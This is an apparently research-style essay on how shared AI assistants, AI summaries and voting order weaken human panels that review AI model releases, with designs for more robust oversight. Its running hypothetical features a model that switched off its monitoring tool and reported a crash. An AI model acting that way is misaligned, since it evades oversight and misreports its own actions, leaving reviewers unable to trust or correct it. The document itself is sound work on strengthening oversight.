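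The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, whether or not the people who wrote them knew it. Across all ten topics, these opinions scored an average of 0.036 lower on representation, and the gap ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 across models. When the researchers compared randomly chosen opinions with the rest, the gap was only about 0.001.

A gap of 0.036 corresponds to about 0.3 points on the human judges' five-point scale. That is small for any one opinion, but it's an average, so a few opinions could have disappeared completely.

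Few people both considered themselves a minority and held unusual opinions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that summaries overlooked the first group's opinions because those people often sounded unsure, and the second group's because their opinions didn't fit the main themes. If the evaluator wrote, "This may be nothing, but three runs looked odd," a summary might overlook the comment for both reasons.

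The study's scoring model is a weakness. Its scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48, and it may have been worse at matching unusual opinions with the summary. The study also had no human-written summaries for comparison. Giving less space to a rare opinion can be fair in a survey of public attitudes, but it's more dangerous in a safety review, where one report may matter more than a hundred routine ones.

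The paper's introduction lists order bias among the problems it identified, but its own test doesn't support this. The researchers gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and checked whether a comment's position affected how well the summary represented it. They found no consistent pattern. They did not test whether people give more weight to the points at the top of the finished summary.

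### A lone concern and three summaries

Small losses can add up when a finding passes through several summaries. Suppose one AI summary condenses the test reports for the red team's leader, a second condenses the leader's report for the review panel, and a third condenses the panel's discussion for the safety board. Each keeps a concern that only one tester raised with probability 0.8. This is an illustrative figure, not a measured one. If the three summaries are independent, the chance that the concern reaches the board is:

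0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

The board would miss the concern almost half the time, even though each summary usually kept it. If each summary kept it 90% of the time, the board would still hear of it only 73% of the time. For the concern to reach the board 95% of the time, each summary would need to keep it about 98.3% of the time. A concern that five testers report separately is more likely to reach the board, because the first summarizer would have to leave out all five reports to lose it.

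The summaries probably wouldn't be independent. If the same model writes all three with similar instructions, a concern that appears in the first may be more likely to appear in the next two. The chance that it survives all three would then be between 0.51 and 0.8.

The calculation also treats a concern as either present or absent, but rewording can weaken it gradually. "The model switched off the monitoring tool and reported a crash" could become "monitoring stopped in 1.5% of runs", and then "minor reliability issues". The board would still receive the concern, but in a form that gave nobody a reason to ask about it.

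### The case for summaries

People leave things out too. Groups concentrate on facts that everyone already knows, and before the Challenger launch, the people passing on information didn't get the engineers' objections to senior officials. Tessler and colleagues provide some direct evidence on how AI compares with people. They asked 155 outsiders to compare the Habermas Machine's statements with those of human mediators who, like most people who write up meetings, weren't professionals. The outsiders rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

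Reviewers also can't read everything. The Habermas Machine's participants wrote an average of 65 words each. A thousand opinions of that length would take about four and a half hours to read at 240 words a minute, and test logs can be far longer. Without an AI summary, reviewers often rely on a summary by an overworked colleague or skim the first few pages.

Delay can also do harm. Tessler and colleagues describe how public consultation helped produce a better system for allocating donated kidneys in the United States, but took 20 years. The Habermas Machine wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes.

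A summary of written material also leaves reviewers with originals to check, unlike a colleague's recollection of a conversation. If the panel keeps the evaluator's report and the test logs available, a reviewer who wonders why monitoring stopped in 1.5% of runs can look it up before voting.

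## When reviewers share an AI assistant, how much is their agreement worth?

A unanimous vote by the five reviewers to approve the model is strong evidence only if they could have made different mistakes. If they all asked the same assistant about the case, one mistake by the assistant could account for all five votes, and the safety board would probably still treat the vote as strong evidence. Simple arithmetic shows how much this correlated error could reduce the panel's accuracy, but it is harder to estimate how often it would happen, because most of the relevant experiments are about politics.

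### Five votes that count as fewer than two

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter if each voter is right more than half the time and they make their errors independently. Suppose the panel has only two options, release or hold, and each reviewer picks the right one 70% of the time. The chance that at least three of the five are right is:

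10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which three or which four reviewers are right.

Now suppose that in half of all cases all the reviewers follow the same assistant, which is also right 70% of the time. In those cases the panel is only as reliable as the assistant, so its overall accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.77.

A loss of seven points is more serious than it may sound because all of it comes from unanimous votes. The table shows how often each vote would occur and how often the majority would be right.

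| Vote | Frequency, independent reviewers | Majority right | Frequency, assistant followed in half of cases | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 99% | 59% | 74% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 93% | 19% | 93% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70% | 22% | 70% |

With the assistant, unanimous votes become more than three times as common and much less reliable. They are even weaker evidence than a four-to-one vote, because in this example reviewers can split only when they have judged for themselves. Real reviewers wouldn't follow an assistant in such an all-or-nothing way. If four followed it and the fifth didn't, a four-to-one vote would be misleading too.

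Condorcet's result also implies that a majority is less reliable than a single reviewer when each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of five reviewers has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 32% of the time. This may apply to the case of the three troubling runs, since four of the reviewers don't know about them. Adding reviewers who had read only the safety case would then make the wrong verdict more likely.

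For ratings, such as a risk score from 1 to 9, statisticians describe the same problem with an effective number of reviewers:

Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of reviewers and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If r is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, they always make the same error. The formula comes from the variance of the reviewers' average, which is (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r) when each reviewer's error has variance σ². The effective number is the number of independent reviewers whose average would have the same variance.

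Five reviewers with r = 0.5 count as 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, independent reviewers. The voting example also has a correlation of 0.5, because the reviewers' errors match completely in half of the cases and are unrelated in the other half. Adding reviewers hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r. Even a hundred reviewers with r = 0.5 count as slightly fewer than two.

Correlation between reviewers' errors most weakens checks that are meant to catch rare errors. The EU AI Act requires two separate checks of a biometric match. If each checker would wrongly confirm 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm 1% of false matches. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will confirm 5.5% (0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9). Two people who privately asked the same chatbot about a match could sincerely believe they had checked it separately.

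Human reviewers aren't fully independent even without AI. All five have read the same safety case, several may work for the same company, and some decisions are hard for everyone. So the 84% is an optimistic baseline, and the practical question is how much correlation the assistant adds.

### Better reviewers and a worse panel

A shared AI assistant can make each reviewer more accurate but the panel less accurate. Suppose five reviewers and their assistant each rate a risk with an error variance of 1, and all six errors are independent. A reviewer who averages their own rating with the assistant's cuts their error variance to 0.5. But if all five do this, the error variance of the panel's average rating rises from 0.20 to 0.30. Averaging across the panel partly cancels the reviewers' own errors, but it doesn't reduce the assistant's error, which is the same in all five ratings.

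More generally, if every reviewer gives the assistant's rating a weight of w and their own a weight of 1 − w, the variance of the panel's average is:

(1 − w)² ÷ 5 + w²

The panel's error is lowest when w is one-sixth, which amounts to treating the assistant as a sixth reviewer. Once w passes one-third, the panel does worse than it would without the assistant. Reviewers would find this hard to notice, because each of them has individually become more accurate.

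These figures assume that the assistant is about as accurate as one person, and a much better assistant would reverse the conclusion. A panel that always followed an assistant with 90% accuracy would be right 90% of the time, compared with 84% for five independent reviewers. To justify having the panel follow its assistant, a company would therefore need to show that the assistant is more than 84% accurate, not just more accurate than the average reviewer, who is right 70% of the time.

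### How far an assistant moves its users

A shared assistant makes reviewers' judgments more correlated only if it changes what they think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) showed early on that it can, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant configured to argue one side. The assistant shifted the opinions in their posts, as evaluated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. A reviewer who lets an AI draft a comment could likewise come to believe the draft.

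In later experiments, talking with a chatbot changed people's opinions more than reading a written message did. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people in the UK rated their agreement with political statements before and after an AI tried to persuade them. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) further than reading a message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. Five reviewers who each discuss a case with a chatbot may therefore end up closer to the position it argues for than if they had all read the same AI-written note.

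The researchers had told those models to persuade, though, and that instruction seems to matter a great deal. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models that argued for a side with models that simply informed people. The models that argued clearly moved opinions, while the ones that informed had no measurable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance was worth caring about. An assistant that reviewers use only to look things up might therefore add little correlation between their judgments. But this may not hold for safety reviews, because people often have settled political views, while a reviewer who has just opened a new safety case may have no view to defend.

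The best evidence on everyday use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

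Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have an openly persuasive conversation.

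Reviewers are in a different position because they start the conversation themselves, about the case they have to decide. The small covert effect should reassure a company worried that a chatbot's hidden slant will gradually change its staff's attitudes to risk. It is less reassuring when five reviewers each ask the chatbot whether to release the model and read its reasons. They are probably somewhere between the two conditions, since they want an answer but the chatbot hasn't been told to persuade them.

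A colleague who disagrees with the assistant may also struggle to undo its influence. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with laypeople, professional canvassers and world championship debaters across 18,978 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose the issue, researched it in advance and could win £1,000. Its advantage seemed to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

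The junior evaluator has one important finding. If the assistant has already given the other four reviewers several pages of reasons to approve, the number of reasons could lead them to give that finding less weight, even if the reasons are weak. However, the people in these experiments talked with one persuader at a time. They didn't then hear from a colleague with direct evidence, who might be more convincing than a debater.

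Political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so this research can't show whether people who use the same assistant make the same errors. It suggests that an assistant has enough influence to make that possible, particularly when people ask it to argue or advise.

### How well models judge safety research

Whether a panel should want that influence depends on how good the assistant's judgement is. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models decide which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a task that resembles part of a reviewer's job. Nobody can look up the right answer, so they scored the models against the preferences of experienced people.

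Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, and each proposal was assigned to four of them. They scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and felt strongly confident after the discussion.

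To estimate how well another expert would do, Baig and colleagues used scores from the two researchers who had discussed the same proposals separately. They excluded each researcher's own discussion partner because the conversation might have influenced the partner's scores. The scores they used matched the answer key 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% for pairs in which another person had scored both proposals, but that covered only 50 of the 92 pairs.

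The models scored between about 41% and 60%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. Guessing would score 50%, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so most of the scores can't be distinguished from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both scored near 50%, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Condorcet's calculation can illustrate what these scores would mean for a panel. Five independent reviewers who are each right 77% of the time reach the right majority verdict 92% of the time. If they all followed an assistant that is right 60% of the time in half of the cases, and judged the rest independently, the panel would be right 76% of the time, slightly less often than a single reviewer. The calculation treats agreement with an answer key as accuracy, and the scores come from choosing between research proposals, so a real assistant could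 do better or worse on decisions about whether to release a model.

The models' errors also followed patterns, which would make them a problem for a panel. Changing the order of the two proposals shifted a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. If all five reviewers paste in the options in the same order with the same question, they could all get advice with the same bias.

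A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The results give this objection some support. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more room to reason, and it reached 69% on pairs of proposals from different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

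Discussion did not generally bring the human researchers closer to colleagues who hadn't taken part in it. Researchers agreed with those in the other pair 53% of the time before the discussions, hardly more than chance, and 49% afterwards. Agreement improved only for judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about, from 59% to 68%. Confidence seems to have been more informative after someone had challenged the judgement, although few judgements were strongly confident.

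An assistant could help settle some of these disagreements, since in 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. But another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% from weighing qualities such as importance and novelty differently. If an assistant persuaded everyone to adopt its view on those points, the panel would agree more without having learned anything.

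Shared instructions can also make every reviewer too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognize unsound machine-learning proposals. With a standard prompt, an older open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, recognized every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of those that experts considered unsound. A more aggressive prompt raised the catch rate to 55.6%, but the model then recognized only 74.4% of the sound proposals. Current models may be less sensitive to the wording. Still, five reviewers who use the same default prompt could all miss the same flaws, and their errors would all favour approval.

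Models may be poor judges of their own work too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A month earlier, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models averaged 65% on such tasks, which include planning research projects.

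If one model helped write the safety case and then advised all five reviewers, it might favour its own arguments in all five conversations. The *TASTE* results can't show whether this would happen, because the same model wrote both proposals in every pair. An assistant may also share faults with the system under review, especially if the same company trained both, and so miss the problems the panel is looking for.

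### Agreement that comes from voting in turn

People's votes can also be correlated without any AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs. Committee members used to vote one after another, so most knew how some colleagues had voted before voting themselves.

Suppose the safety panel did the same. The chair and the security engineer vote to approve the model, but the lawyer privately favours holding it back. If the lawyer thinks the other two are equally good judges, their two opinions outweigh the lawyer's one, and the lawyer can reasonably vote to approve. The lawyer's vote adds no information, but the outside assessor and the evaluator may follow for the same reason. Economists call this an information cascade.

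The result is a unanimous vote based on two judgements. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, the first two are both right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%. When they agree, they are right 84% of the time (0.49 ÷ 0.58), compared with 99% for five independent reviewers who agree. As with the shared assistant, the group loses information even though each person acts sensibly.

Herding is hard to measure because votes can also match when the evidence for a drug is clear. In *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees*, Newham and Midjord (2018) used a dataset of more than ten thousand votes to compare sequential voting with the simultaneous voting that the FDA later adopted because of concerns about herding and momentum. They fitted a statistical model of how experts combine their own assessment with the votes they have already heard.

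*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2019) estimates that about half of the panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. On average, 9% of the votes cast in sequence were herd votes of this kind. The second figure is much lower, probably because earlier votes often agree with what a panellist already thinks. Both figures depend on the assumptions of the paper's model, since nobody recorded the panellists' private views before they voted.

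*Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes the 2007 reform, in which the committees kept voting in public but replaced spoken votes in turn with visible votes cast at the same time. One reason the paper discusses for public voting is the suspicion that experts collude with drug companies. An oversight team could adopt this arrangement, because it puts every member's name on the record without letting anyone copy an earlier vote.

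But simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of the discussion. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined transcripts of an FDA panel on circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005, when some meetings used simultaneous votes. Where people sat determined when they spoke, and those who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority under both voting methods.

This looks like the opposite of herding, which should lead late voters to join the majority. Early speakers may win over the undecided members, leaving late speakers who disagree with few people to persuade. That would fit Dubrovsky and colleagues' finding that first advocates have more influence. But the study included only votes with a minority, which excludes the unanimous votes where herding would be most complete, and the evidence from simultaneous voting was fairly weak (p = 0.045).

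A shared assistant is harder to deal with than a bad voting order. A transcript shows who spoke or voted first, and a chair can change the order at the next meeting. Reviewers who consult a chatbot privately may leave no record that the others can see, though an assistant the group uses together gives its advice in front of everyone. A chatbot's influence also comes before the vote, and if reviewers have already taken its advice, voting simultaneously won't make their votes independent.

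Suppose four reviewers vote to approve after consulting the same chatbot, which had access only to the safety case, and the junior evaluator votes to hold. The four votes may reflect little more than one reading of the safety case, while the evaluator's vote rests on three runs that the chatbot had no access to. The panel's rules determine whether one such vote should be enough to stop a release, but counting it as one opinion against four would overstate the case for approval.

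## How should an oversight team that uses AI be set up and tested?

A voting rule can give weight to the one reviewer who knows about the three runs, but the panel would do better to learn about the runs before it votes. A six-step procedure could help it do that. Researchers have studied most of the steps separately, some with AI and some decades ago without it, but the full sequence is an inference from those studies.

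| Step | Main options | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Private judgement | Before or after seeing AI output | Older experiments; inference about AI |
| Pooling facts | Open meeting, nominal group, Delphi, AI facilitator | Older experiments; mixed results with AI |
| Summary | None, AI summary, AI summary that members correct | Experiments with AI |
| Challenge | Assigned advocate, sincere dissenter, AI advocate | Older experiments; a few with AI |
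| Vote | In turn or at once; one, two or three votes to stop a release | Older evidence on order; calculation on thresholds |
| Record | Verdict only, or reasons and dissent too | Mostly inference |

### Judging alone before asking the AI

Before anyone discusses the safety case or opens an AI assistant, each of the five reviewers reads it and the test results behind it, then fills in a form with a risk rating, a provisional verdict and the reasons for that verdict. The form should also have a space for anything relevant that the safety case leaves out, which would give the junior evaluator a routine place to report the three runs.

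Reviewers could instead start from an AI summary. This saves time and may be unavoidable when the test logs run to thousands of pages, but they may adopt the AI's view before forming their own. Groups seem especially prone to this. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which groups relied too much on AI recommendations more often than individuals did.

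Chiang and colleagues had participants make a private prediction before they saw the AI's, and Córdova and colleagues collected a private first choice before the chat began. Both did this in every condition, so neither experiment can show that it helps. Older hidden-profile studies offer better evidence for a related recommendation, that reviewers should keep their ratings to themselves until they have gone through the facts.

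A reasonable compromise is to let reviewers use AI at this stage to find passages, but not to rate the risk or suggest a verdict. Nobody has tested this arrangement on a review panel.

### Nominal groups and the Delphi method

Two established methods build a group's answer from private judgements. In the nominal group technique, members write down their own estimates, discuss them face to face, and then write final estimates alone. The group's answer is the average or median of these. In the Delphi method, members never meet. They answer a questionnaire anonymously and can add comments. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of both, and they answer again. After two or more rounds, the coordinator combines the final answers.

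Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, compared nominal groups and Delphi groups with ordinary meetings and with markets in which people trade bets on the answer. They divided 227 students into 44 groups, 11 for each method, and asked ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. Overall, the methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi groups did better than meetings on two questions and equally well on the other eight. Delphi groups were also more accurate than the simple average of their members' first estimates, while nominal groups improved little on that average.

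Earlier results slightly favour structured methods. Graefe and Armstrong recount a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright in which Delphi beat unstructured groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. When they left out two studies that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, Delphi had three wins, one loss and two ties. A 1973 experiment found nominal groups more accurate than both meetings and Delphi, but a 1981 experiment found no differences.

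Graefe and Armstrong deliberately chose questions on which no member had special knowledge, and nobody in their groups outranked anyone else. Their results suggest that either method is safe to use for a risk rating, with perhaps a small gain from Delphi. But they are very little evidence on the panel's main problem, which is whether either method would bring out the three runs.

Combining ratings by the median could even hide what the runs showed. Suppose the reviewers first rate the risk 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6, and the evaluator, who gave the 6, raises it to 9 after checking the logs again. If nobody else changes their rating, the median is still 4. The median keeps one extreme rating from swaying the result, whether that rating is a wild guess or rests on decisive evidence. The panel should read the reasons behind any outlying rating before it combines the numbers.

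Delphi would keep the chair from dominating, and it suits reviewers in different places, but nobody can question the evaluator directly about what happened in the three runs. A panel that can meet, or at least talk by phone, should probably use the nominal group technique, with the added rule that everyone reports facts before anyone reveals a rating. Graefe and Armstrong's participants also found the nominal groups and the meetings more cooperative and effective than the computer-based methods, which may matter if reviewers have to accept the result.

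An AI facilitator could ask for missing evidence during the round of facts, though only one of the two large experiments found that groups made better decisions with an AI facilitator. In that experiment, Córdova and colleagues combined three kinds of message, so the results don't show which of them helped.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) replaces the human experts with language models that have different personas, and uses another model as the mediator. The appeal is that expert elicitation is often expensive and slow, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Some participants in the workshop that led to that paper worried that AI stand-ins were too new and lacked empirical support, but there was also strong interest in finding out whether they work. An AI panel could give the reviewers a second estimate to compare with their own.

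### Correcting the summary before anyone relies on it

After the round of facts, an AI can draft a summary of what the reviewers reported. A red team of seventy needs one, but a small panel may not, since five people can read one another's forms in the time it takes to check a summary.

Since an AI summary can steer a group without anyone noticing, the members should correct it before they use it. Each reviewer should check that the summary includes their points in words they accept, and the panel should keep the original forms attached. The closest support from an AI experiment comes from the Habermas Machine, whose users preferred statements that the system had revised after they criticized them. This preference doesn't show that the revised statements helped them make better decisions.

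The panel could also keep some of the riskier content out of summaries by telling the summarizer to list facts with their sources and forbidding it to propose a rating or describe how far the members agree. Both restrictions are based on inferences from transcripts in which an AI seemed to shape the outcome by restating numbers and claiming agreement.

### Sincere, assigned and artificial dissent

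Once the panel has shared the facts, someone should argue against the verdict it favours. The traditional way is to assign a member to argue the opposite case as devil's advocate, whatever they believe. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports that reviews from the 1990s found this improved group decisions. Part of that benefit might come from the structured debate itself, whether or not the disagreement is real.

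Nemeth and colleagues tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments, in which participants read arguments about a compensation case, believing the arguments came from other group members. Two of these supposed members agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In some conditions, another argued for a high figure, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical either way, but people who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held, instead of considering the case more widely.

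In a further experiment in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. A sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. Even the advocate who believed the argument was less effective than a sincere dissenter, so listeners may feel free to discount an argument because it was assigned. Neither experiment scored a group's decision against a correct answer.

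Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden-profile task with four job candidates and varied which candidates the members preferred before they talked.

| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody was right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and someone was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

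The remaining 19 groups had all the information from the start, and every one of them chose correctly. Disagreement helped even when every member initially favored a wrong candidate, although that result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044). Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 minutes for groups that agreed, and brought up 71% of the available information instead of 54%. It made no difference to their success whether one member dissented or all three wanted different candidates.

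A chair can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but can find out who already disagrees. The private ratings would show that the evaluator is more worried than the others, and the panel could then have the evaluator speak before the chair. The organization could also choose reviewers from teams that tend to start from different views. If the first ratings are nearly identical, the panel might add a reviewer or use a substitute for real dissent. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth recommends spending several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, and calls this about as close to real dissent as a group can get without a dissenter.

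A newer option is to have an AI play devil's advocate, which spares any member the unpopularity of the role. Chiang and colleagues ran the first substantial test, using GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. Their 120 groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with recommendations from a separate AI that was right about two-thirds of the time. In some groups the advocate challenged the majority's view, and in others it challenged the separate AI's recommendation. Each kind of advocate either posted three criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

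Only the version of the advocate that kept arguing against the AI's recommendation raised accuracy (p = 0.047). The study compared each of four versions with groups that had no advocate, so a result this close to the threshold could easily be luck. The gain also came mainly on defendants like those in the recommending AI's training data. A good advocate would have been most valuable on unfamiliar cases, where that AI was right only 37.5% of the time. People in groups with this version rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, although they had performed best, so a panel shouldn't judge an AI advocate by whether members enjoy it.

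Later work focuses more on participants' experience than on the accuracy of their decisions. In Lee and colleagues' study, AI counterarguments left juniors more satisfied, while revoicing made them feel less safe. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) quotes a junior who felt less isolated with an AI advocate, but it describes the effect on decisions as subtle. It also hypothesizes that moderate challenge improves decisions while too much overloads the group.

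If the panel has used an AI assistant, the challenger should therefore question the assistant's reasoning as well as the majority's. The challenger should probably be a different model from the assistant. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three different leading models made more accurate forecasts after reviewing one another's work, while copies of the same model did not improve. Those were models advising models, so applying the result to a human panel is a guess.

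### Turning a dispute into a test

A team can settle some disagreements by running a test instead of arguing further. Suppose the security engineer thinks the monitoring tool crashed, and the evaluator thinks the model switched it off. Someone can rerun the task with a separate log of every command to find out.

Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in this way in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published in *PNAS* in June 2026. In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design a decisive experiment together. These researchers disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and whether they overestimate more when those faces also belong to a minority in their own community. Language models extracted and organized the competing claims and drafted possible experiments. The researchers refined the drafts and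 ran two experiments. People did overestimate more when the faces belonged to a minority in their own community, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the results.

This convergence is more useful than agreement on a well-worded summary because it came from new evidence. But Mellers and colleagues did not compare the AI-assisted process with an ordinary adversarial collaboration or any other way of settling disputes, so the scientists might have done as well without the AI. The safety panel could borrow the format with little effort by asking the AI what each side predicts and which test would tell the predictions apart, then having the engineer and the evaluator agree on the test before anyone runs it.

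### How many votes should stop a release?

The reviewers then vote at the same time, with their names attached, as American drug advisory committees have done since 2007. The remaining question is how many reviewers must vote "hold" to stop a release.

If each of the five reviewers independently spots a real flaw 30% of the time, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that at least one of them spots it, but only a 16% chance that at least three do. If each also wrongly flags 5% of sound models, a panel that needs only one vote to stop a model will wrongly stop 23% of sound models (1 − 0.95⁵), compared with about 0.1% under majority rule. The table applies these rates to 1,000 models, of which 100 have a serious flaw.

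| Votes needed to stop | Flaws caught | False alarms | Flawed models released | Sound models held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | 23% | 17 | 204 |
| Two | 47% | 2% | 53 | 20 |
| Three (majority) | 16% | 0.1% | 84 | 1 |

The best rule depends on how bad each error is. If releasing a flawed model is ten times as bad as needlessly holding back a sound one, and each needless hold counts as one unit of harm, the one-vote rule totals 17 × 10 + 204 = 374 units. The two-vote rule totals 550 and majority rule 841, so the one-vote rule is best. If releasing a flawed model is only twice as bad, the totals are 238, 126 and 169, and the two-vote rule is best.

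In general, the expected cost per model is:

π(1 − c)M + (1 − π)fH

Here π is the share of models with a flaw, c the share of flaws the panel catches, f its false alarm rate, M the harm from a miss and H the harm from a needless hold. With these numbers, the one-vote rule is best when a miss is more than about 5 times as bad as a needless hold. Majority rule is best only when a miss is less than about 0.6 times as bad, which is hard to imagine for a serious safety flaw. When flaws are rarer, there are more sound models to hold back by mistake. If only 1% of models are flawed, a miss has to be about 56 times as bad as a needless hold before one vote should be enough.

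A shared assistant especially undermines the one-vote rule, which works because five people look in different places. If all five reviewers follow the assistant in half of the cases, and it spots 30% of flaws, as each reviewer does alone, the catch rate falls from 83% to 57%.

The rates may also change with the rule. A reviewer who can stop a release alone may hesitate to use that power in front of a chair who wants to approve it, or may look less carefully because four colleagues can also stop the release. Both effects are conjectures, but they are reasons to measure the 30% and the 5% under the rule the panel uses.

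A panel can avoid much of the trade-off by separating a pause from a refusal. Any one reviewer can pause the release, and someone then investigates the specific concern. Suppose the investigation confirms 90% of real flaws and clears 90% of false alarms. The panel would then stop 75% of flawed models (0.83 × 0.9) and about 2% of sound ones (0.23 × 0.1). It would catch many more flawed models than under the two-vote rule, with the same false alarm rate but many short delays. Pausing also suits the three runs, because the two-vote rule would fail unless the evaluator persuaded somebody, while a pause only requires the evaluator to ask for the logs.

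### What to write down

The shortest record is a signed verdict. It is quick and protects reviewers from having their doubts quoted later, but it hides any disagreement from the safety board. A fuller record would include the private ratings, the final votes, the reasons, and any dissent in the dissenter's own words. It would also list the AI tools the panel used, their instructions and output, and when each reviewer saw them. Without these details about AI use, nobody can later work out whether five similar opinions came from one chatbot.

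Indirect experimental evidence supports showing people the reasons behind opposing views. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 181 people on workplace policies such as the minimum wage. Some participants explored a display of other people's views, which included recordings, collected by an AI interviewer, of the experiences behind those views. These participants saw the decisions as more legitimate and trusted the process more, although every decision they were shown went against their stated preferences.

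On a safety panel, a reviewer who loses the vote and understands why may be more willing to work on the next case. But if the panel was wrong, it would be better for that reviewer to stay dissatisfied and take the concern to the board. The record should therefore give dissenters a way to escalate their concerns as well as an explanation of the decision.

### Planting flaws in practice cases

To measure a panel's accuracy, an organization has to make cases with known answers. It can take an old safety case, add a flaw, and give the decisive evidence to only one reviewer, as researchers do in a hidden profile. Other cases should contain no planted flaw, because otherwise a panel that stops everything would get a perfect score.

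For each planted flaw, the test should score separately whether the reviewer who had the evidence mentioned it, whether the AI summary kept it, whether the other reviewers could recall it afterwards, and whether it changed the verdict. Suppose that out of 20 planted flaws, reviewers mention 18, the summaries keep 17, the other reviewers recall 16, and the panel stops 7 releases. A better facilitator or summarizer would hardly help this panel, because its problem is how it weighs the evidence it hears. If reviewers had mentioned only 7 flaws, the team would need to fix the first step, getting reviewers to share their evidence.

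Someone outside the panel should write the planted flaws and vary them, because reviewers who have seen three disabled monitoring tools will look for a fourth. The results will still somewhat overstate how well the panel detects flaws, because people are more alert when they suspect a test and planted flaws are limited to those someone could think of.

### Checking summaries against transcripts

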